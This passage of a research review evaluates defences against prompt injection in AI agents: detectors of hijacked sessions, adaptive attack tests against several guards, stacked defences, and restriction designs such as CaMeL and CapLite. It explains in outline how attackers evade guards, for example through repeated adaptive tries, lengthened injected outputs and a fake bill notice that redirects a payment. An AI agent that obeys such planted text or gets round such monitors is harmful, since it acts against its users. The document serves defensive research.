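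New tools increase false positives. As coverage fell from 100% to zero, the false-positive rate at the original threshold rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for behaviour and tools, and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the sequence network. Hiding tool names during training kept the sequence network's rate between 5% and 7%, but it doesn't solve every threshold problem. A different network reads a numerical representation of each step's text, so it has no placeholder for unknown tools. It caught about 80% of attacks in familiar areas, but only 34.5% when banking was the new area and 62.0% when email was.

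Resetting a detector's threshold on unlabelled local sessions limits the number of alarms but can't restore the detector's ability to tell attacks from harmless work. When Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 sessions from a new area, false alarms for behaviour and tools fell to between 22% and 31%. The sequence network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a prevalence of 2%.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

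With π for the prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate,

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

If 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacks, a guard that catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless sessions would raise 16 true alarms and 196 false ones (20% of 980). Its precision would be 16/212, or about 0.075, so an analyst would read about 13 flagged sessions for each real attack.

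If the false-positive rate were 1% and the detection rate stayed the same, the guard would raise about 10 false alarms, and its precision would rise to 0.62. Catching all 20 attacks at the old false-positive rate would raise precision only to 0.093.

Even a 1% false positive rate is too high if attacks are rare enough. With one attack in 1,000 sessions, precision falls to about 0.074. The rate also has to apply to whole sessions, because an independent 1% rate on each of four tool outputs becomes about 3.9% per session. In the example with 20 attacks, that produces 39 false alarms and a precision of about 0.29.

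The measured results are close to the illustration. The table shows results for AgentDrift sessions with familiar tools. About half of these sessions were attacks, and the precision shown is recalculated for a prevalence of 2%. AlignmentCheck uses the decision rule that Meta released with it, and the other detectors use the 80% threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
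|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Words | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | at least 0.77 |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama) | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck (Claude) | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

At this prevalence, the detector raised 12 false alarms for every real attack despite its AUROC of 0.879. The sequence network caught fewer attacks but had three times the precision because it flagged far fewer harmless sessions.

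Precision also depends on the type of harmless sessions in the test. About 27% of those in the table are hard negatives. The precision for behaviour and tools would be 0.117 if none of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, and 0.039 if all of them were.

The 2% prevalence is an assumption, because nobody knows what fraction of a typical company's sessions contain a successful hijack. Abbasi and colleagues went no lower than 1% in their main results because their test set was too small. A defender can still put a range of plausible values into the formula and see how many alarms a day to expect at each.

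### Testing on a different benchmark

The word-based detector's near-perfect score comes from AgentDrift's templates. For example, the string "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training sessions but in only 5% of the attacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues found that removing digits or names barely lowered the score, because many other words also predicted the category.

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on recorded sessions from five models on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.473 and 0.520 on 2,294 sessions with a successful attack and 392 without any attack. One of these detectors, a text-embedding network, had an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift.

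A detector could fail to transfer because the new benchmark is too hard. To check this, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on other AgentDojo tasks. The detectors scored between 0.741 and 0.996, so the sessions do contain usable signals. But some of those signals are shortcuts, because a detector can score highly by recognising phrases from AgentDojo's stock attacks. Five fixed phrases from these attacks appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, and searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998.

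The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of success, and only 7.5% of the AgentDojo calls used a tool from AgentDrift. The experiment can't show which of these differences caused the failure.

AlignmentCheck did transfer to AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. This is good evidence that comparing actions with the user's request transfers better than relying on patterns learned from one benchmark, though the scores may be somewhat inflated because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

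The alarms may still not be usable. With Llama, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule caught 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 17.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a prevalence of 2%. With Claude, it caught 88.3% and flagged only 3.8%, for a much higher precision of 0.320. However, the 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.203 to 0.591, and the same combination's precision on AgentDrift was only 0.054. Precision therefore depends on both the model and the kind of session.

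The results that *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports from Meta's own test would give a precision of about 0.40 at the same prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues used neither Meta's default model nor the classifier that normally runs alongside AlignmentCheck, so their results apply to the prompt, not to LlamaFirewall as a whole.

AlignmentCheck was also fairly good at not flagging attacks that the agent ignored. Of 4,987 unsuccessful AgentDojo attacks, it flagged 21.2% with Llama and 6.3% with Claude. A word-based detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%, since the planted text is in the session whether or not the agent obeys it.

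### Seven recommendations

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a trace detector should:

1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold, for stated prevalences such as 1% to 10%. They also recommend average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, adjusted to those prevalences.
2. Say which harmless sessions the precision is based on, and give error rates for each type of harmless session and attack.
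3. Report tool coverage, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Fix thresholds without test data and report how they perform on every test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple text classifier to reveal shortcuts, and change any feature an attacker controls.
6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train a detector on that benchmark for comparison, and say how ignored attacks are labelled.
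7. Test ready-made judges in the same way, including their own decision rules at a stated prevalence.

The fifth recommendation comes from the finding that the detectors using behaviour relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can influence. When Abbasi and colleagues made the injected outputs longer, the share of attacks caught using behaviour and tools fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't test whether an agent would still obey the longer injections.

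### Measuring the effect on the agent's work

These recommendations are for detectors that audit finished sessions, where a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. For a guard that blocks calls or ends sessions, the evaluator also has to report utility.

A detector that blocks attacks can also stop the agent from completing harmless tasks, so an evaluation should measure both. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues tried a ProtectAI classifier that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool output. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested AgentDojo's built-in detector with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 57.7% to 8.0%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.0% to 41.5%. They also tested a language model that removes suspicious text from tool outputs and lets the agent continue. With this defence, none of the same attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 74.1%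 of harmless tasks.

Some benchmarks can't show such a loss. InjecAgent, on which Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard, uses fixed tool outputs and doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task. An evaluator who uses it needs a second test of whether the agent still completes harmless tasks.

A drop in utility doesn't always come from the guard. Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at nine tasks that the agent completed less reliably with their text-removing guard. In seven, the guard had kept everything the agent needed, and the agent made a mistake. An evaluator should therefore run each harmless task several times, with and without the guard, and read the failures before deciding how much the guard reduces utility.

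## Testing against attackers who adapt to the guard

Most of the results so far come from static attacks, which are written without the guard in mind. An adaptive attacker knows about the guard and keeps revising the attack based on what happens. To test a guard against adaptive attacks, researchers have to act as the attacker themselves, and when they do, the guard usually performs much worse.

### Why success on stock attacks says little

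A static test measures a guard's average performance over a fixed set of attacks. If the guard stops 99 of 100 stock attacks, the attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker who finds the one that works can reuse it and succeed almost every time.

Stock attacks are also public, so developers can tune their guards to them. He et al. suspect that language models have already seen many of these attacks in training. They point to PromptArmor, which only prompts an off-the-shelf model but beat most purpose-built classifiers in their static test. If the model saw AgentDojo's attacks in training, its near-perfect score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it would catch a new attack.

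In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of them.

### What a convincing test states

A reader can't interpret an adaptive result without knowing how strong the attacker was. That depends on at least four things.

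An attack's success depends partly on what the attacker knows about the guard. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a guard that reruns the agent with the user's task hidden, and succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it works and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because a guard that relies on secrecy fails once its design is known. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption. Its attacker controls at least one source of text that the agent reads, but can't alter the model or the software that enforces the rules.

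Evaluators should also state what feedback the attacker gets. At a minimum, attackers learn whether the attack worked. They may also see which calls the guard blocked, or the guard's confidence score. Anyone can download an open classifier and score any text with it, whereas a guard inside a company's private agent gives an outsider very little feedback.

Allowing repeated attempts can raise an attacker's success rate more than tenfold. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, they would succeed in 38% of cases with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The reported figures are lower, probably because attacks fail in some cases however often the attacker tries.

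Finally, evaluators should state whether the attackers included people. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants together beat the defence every time, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants because it pits hundreds of people against one program, but a real guard may also face hundreds of people.

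*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that robustness also falls as the attacking model gets stronger. The paper describes earlier adaptive tests as hard to compare because few come with an implementation that others can rerun.

### AttriGuard's test: up to 200 tries per case

Some developers have attacked their own guards. This is better than not trying, but they may miss the same weakness in testing that they missed in design. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from image recognition, where researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run adaptive tests.

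He et al. drew 61 random cases from AgentDojo and gave an automated attacker up to 200 tries at each. The attacker knew the defence's design and the user's task, and could see the guard's responses. AttriGuard, which checks whether the agent would still make a call after a model has toned down the outside text, did far better than the alternatives. The table shows attack success rates in percent. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections, so it has no result on Gemini.

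| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: stock attacks | Gemini 2.5 Flash: adaptive | Llama-3.3-70B: stock attacks | Llama-3.3-70B: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| PromptArmor | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| PIGuard | 4.9 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| MELON | 0.0 | 82.0 | not tested | not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | not tested | 1.6 | 24.6 |

Three of the defences on Gemini stopped every stock attack in this sample and so scored the same on the static test, but their results against adaptive attacks range from 6.6% to 82.0%.

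The attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in 4 of 61 cases (6.6%), which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 16%. PromptArmor's interval is about 20% to 42%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. With 500 tries per case, the attacker's success rate stayed at 6.6% against AttriGuard but rose to 90.2% against MELON.

AttriGuard will probably do worse in practice, for two reasons. First, He et al. tested it at its strictest level of rewriting, which lets the agent complete fewer harmless tasks than the level in their main experiments. Second, their attacker seems weaker than the one from Nasr et al. that it was based on. Their version beat MetaSecAlign 24.6% of the time, while the original beat it 96% of the time on the same benchmark. The two teams used different cases and budgets, but the gap is large enough that AttriGuard's 6.6% is better read as a minimum.

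All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Such a visit can pass for a helpful step in many tasks, so the agent needed little persuasion and the rewriting had little to remove. According to He and colleagues, the result depends on how closely the attacker's goal resembles something the user might want. Variant B of the bill attack is about as close as possible, because its false notice redirects a payment that the user expects.

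### WARD's test: before and after adversarial training

Both the smaller and larger versions of WARD, the guard for web agents, became much harder to beat after the final training stage, by about the same amount. Cao and colleagues gave an attacker up to ten tries per case, twice as many as in training. It beat the larger version in 21.9% of cases before that stage and 3.1% after it.

The websites in this test were new to the guard, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote the attacks in both training and testing, so the guard may have learned how that model tends to write. Cao and colleagues argue that the attacks differ because the attacker writes each one for a particular page. The content does differ, but the model's phrasing can still be similar across pages.

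A second test deals with this objection. It uses PIArena, an attack framework from another group, with GPT-5.1 as the attacker and 1,700 tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against either version of WARD and 92% of the time against both PromptArmor and the first Prompt Guard.

This is stronger evidence, since WARD's training included neither the attacker nor the tasks. But Cao and colleagues give no false-positive rate for these documents. A guard trained only on web pages might flag plain documents indiscriminately, which would also keep attack success low. They also didn't run this test on WARD without its final training stage, so we don't know how much that stage contributed to the 3% result.

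### AgentShield's test: none of 43

Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 adaptive attacks by hand to test AgentShield, which uses fake tools, fake credentials and lists of allowed values to catch hijacked agents. Some of the attacks assume the attacker knows only that a defence exists, some assume the attacker knows the names of the fake tools, and the rest assume the attacker knows everything about the traps. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages on four models.

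On GPT-4o-mini, 43 runs ended in a successful attack and AgentShield detected all 43. That sounds like a perfect score, but 43 is a small number. If the true evasion rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no evasions is

(1 − p)⁴³,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.067. So the result rules out an evasion rate above roughly 7% at 95% confidence, and nothing lower. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer, 3/43 ≈ 0.07.)

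Even the 7% limit is optimistic, because the runs aren't independent. Each attack ran nine times per model, so the 43 successes could come from as few as five different attacks. If those successes amounted to 15 independent trials, the limit would be 18%.

Results on the other models show that a small sample can miss evasions. On Llama 3.3, 5 of 17 successful attacks evaded AgentShield, and on DeepSeek-V3, 2 of 24 did. GPT-5-mini obeyed none of the attacks, so its results provide no evidence about evasion. Rassul and Rashid trace all seven evasions to two gaps in how AgentShield checks arguments and consider both fixable, which is probably right. However, the attacks were set in advance, using knowledge of AgentShield's design but no feedback from it. An attacker who could keep trying would look for other gaps.

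### Fresh attacks for every defence

A developer's own test usually covers one guard and a few rivals. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, a benchmark that generates new attacks for each combination of agent and defence, to test ten defences and five models. They made the attacker deliberately weak. It knows in general what kinds of defence exist, but not which one is running or what the user will ask. It learns only how often an attack succeeded and gets six rounds of revision.

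This was enough to change the picture for most defences that had looked strong. The table shows attack success with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence | How it works | Stock attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plan made in advance, with a model checking departures from it | 2.6% | 6.4% |

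Against some weak defences, the new attacks did worse than the stock attacks, because Ma and colleagues required every new attack to differ from the ones it started from. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the results for the new attacks aren't an upper limit on how well an attacker could do.

Three adaptive attackers beat PIGuard at very different rates, so a test has to describe its attacker in more detail than the word "adaptive" provides. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's attacker succeeded 4.6% of the time. The attacker that He and colleagues used, which had up to 200 tries and could see the guard's decisions, succeeded 52.5% of the time with the same model. Nasr and colleagues' attacker, which also saw the classifier's confidence score, succeeded 71% of the time.

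Ma and colleagues also sorted the user's tasks by how much they leave to outside text. Some requests specify every detail, such as a new postal address. Others name the action but leave the details to a file, such as a request to pay the bill in a file. The loosest requests leave even the choice of action open, such as telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the fresh attacks succeeded less often when the request was more precise, in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and 54.2% with the loosest ones.

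Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences that restrict the agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% in every category. ROPE and AutoDojo share several authors, so an outside test of ROPE would be useful.

### Adding more guards

If an attacker can beat one guard, a defender may want to install several. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works by building 13 defences into one system and comparing 66 set-ups, from no defence to four at once, on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

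Without defences, the agent completed 80% of harmless tasks. One stack of four defences marks outside text, cleans it with two methods and checks every call against the user's request. It stopped every stock attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks (5%). A lighter stack, which puts boundary markers around tool outputs and removes tools that the task doesn't need, let through 0.4% of stock attacks. With it, the agent completed 31 of 40 harmless tasks (77.5%) and used 40% fewer tokens than an undefended agent.

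Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks for each complete stack. Eight of 100 succeeded against the four-defence stack and 8 of 100 against the lighter one. With so few attacks, each true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the two stacks may not be equally secure. But there is no sign that the heavier stack, with which the agent completed fewer tasks, gave any more protection.

Under stock attacks, the four-defence stack had also kept the agent from making any call that changes something, such as sending a message or editing a file. Under the tailored attacks, the agent made such a call or carried out the attacker's goal in 39% of runs with the four-defence stack and 31% with the lighter stack. Some of those calls may have been part of the user's task, but the agent had made none under stock attacks at least partly because it could hardly act.

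Chen and colleagues attribute 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with each other, and only 6 to a single defence. They also traced the damage step by step in other stacks. In one case, a defence that rewords text changed a message that the user wanted posted exactly as written. In another, a defence added its marker to a file's number, and the tool could no longer find the file.

When Chen and colleagues kept a record of where the cleaned text had come from, the four-defence stack completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 5%, and still no stock attack succeeded. The lighter stack had completed more than twice as many without this repair. A defender who combines guards has to test the whole combination, in the order the guards will run, on both harmless tasks and tailored attacks.

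### The case for restricting the agent instead

Critics of detection take these results as a reason to stop relying on it. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form changes the command that a website sends to its database. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text purely as data, not by getting better at recognizing malicious text. A language model can't separate instructions from data so cleanly, and a guard that is a language model has the same weakness. The critics therefore want software outside the model to decide what the agent may do.

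CaMeL is a prominent design of this kind. One model sees the user's request but no outside text and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. In variant A of the bill attack, the program already exists when the agent opens the bill, so the planted text can't add an email to it.

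CaMeL has done well in security tests. None of the stock attacks that He and colleagues ran on AgentDojo succeeded against it, and Ma and colleagues rate it the most effective overall of their ten defences. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model.

Narisetty and colleagues favor these designs but warn that researchers have tested them mostly on stock attacks too. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, in which a language model writes rules for each task and software enforces them. Stock attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written specifically to defeat Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point because they used one attack template and a weak agent.

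Restriction also can't stop an attack that the rules allow, even if those rules are enforced perfectly. When Xu and colleagues had each of their 15 models write its own Progent rules, stock attacks got through on 14 of the models, 676 times in all.

### What CaMeL costs

Defenders of detection point first to the price. Estimates of it differ widely, as the table shows.

| Source | Agent's model | Tasks completed: undefended, then with CaMeL | Tokens compared with undefended |
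|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues | o3 | 84%, 77% | 2.8× input, 2.7× output |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6%, 38.0% | 10.6× input, 28× output |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8%, 37.0% | 3.9× input, 6.9× output |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0%, 30.0% | 4.9× |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open models, mostly small | 59.4%, 24.9% | 3.3× |

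The first row counts tasks completed under attack, and the other rows count harmless tasks. For the median AgentDojo task, Bhagwatkar et al. give token figures that match the first row to two decimal places. He et al. measured tokens during an attack and found that a task on Gemini took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that 30% of harmless tasks were completed with CaMeL, close to the lower figures in the table. For agents that operate a desktop computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 1.6 times the input tokens and 35 times the output tokens on 17 tasks.

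CaMeL's own developers reported the smallest loss in the table, and they used the strongest model. Both facts probably matter. CaMeL requires a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data, and Xu and colleagues found that one small model's program failed to run in 68% of the sessions they tested. CaMeL also requires each tool's output format to be documented in advance, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes as a modest, one-time job that is necessary for reasonable results. A company with a strong model and well-documented tools could therefore expect a smaller loss than the table's lower rows suggest. Some loss is still likely, since Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of their five models.

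The policy checks that protect CaMeL from attacks also account for part of its drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with these checks switched off, and injections got through. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

A newer design suggests that the extra token use, at least, is avoidable. Xu and colleagues' CapLite takes its rules from the tools' definitions instead of asking a model to write them. Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite fixes which calls may change anything, and it lets those calls use only recipients, amounts and other key values that appear in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 39% fewer tokens than an undefended agent. But agents using it completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. Xu and colleagues attribute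 most of the gap to small models that plan badly.

### The case for detecting what gets through

The second argument for detection is that every preventive measure sometimes fails. Rassul and Rashid point out that a system built only to prevent attacks gives no sign when one succeeds. If a Progent rule wrongly permits a transfer, Progent does not report it, but a separate detector might still raise an alarm in time for the bank to recall the money.

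A detector can also help limit how many attempts an attacker gets. The adaptive tests in this section let the attacker fail 200 or even 500 times without consequence. In real use, each failure may log an alarm, and a company that sees fifty alarms from one sender can block that sender. This helps less against an attacker who practises on a private copy of the guard.

Nasr and colleagues beat every detector they tried, but still call detectors useful as a limited part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Narisetty and colleagues also accept them as one layer among several, and Rassul and Rashid present AgentShield as an addition to prevention. So the two camps mostly disagree about what a defender should rely on when an action can't be undone. In that case the critics have the better argument, because a guard that stops 93% of determined attacks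 on a payment agent will eventually let one through. For an agent that summarises web pages, preventing a bad summary wouldn't be worth losing half its completed tasks.

Restriction has the same difficulty with the bill as detection does, because the account number has to come from a file that CaMeL doesn't trust. A policy on payments to accounts found in such files must either block both variant B and the legitimate bill or allow both. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's evaluation was a payment that followed a document's directions, which CaMeL's developers place outside its threat model.

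With CapLite, if the account number on the bill appears only in the file, the agent stops and asks the user to confirm it. The user can compare it with an earlier invoice or call the supplier. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, no user was there to answer, so every such question counted as a failed task. These questions made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on harmless tasks.
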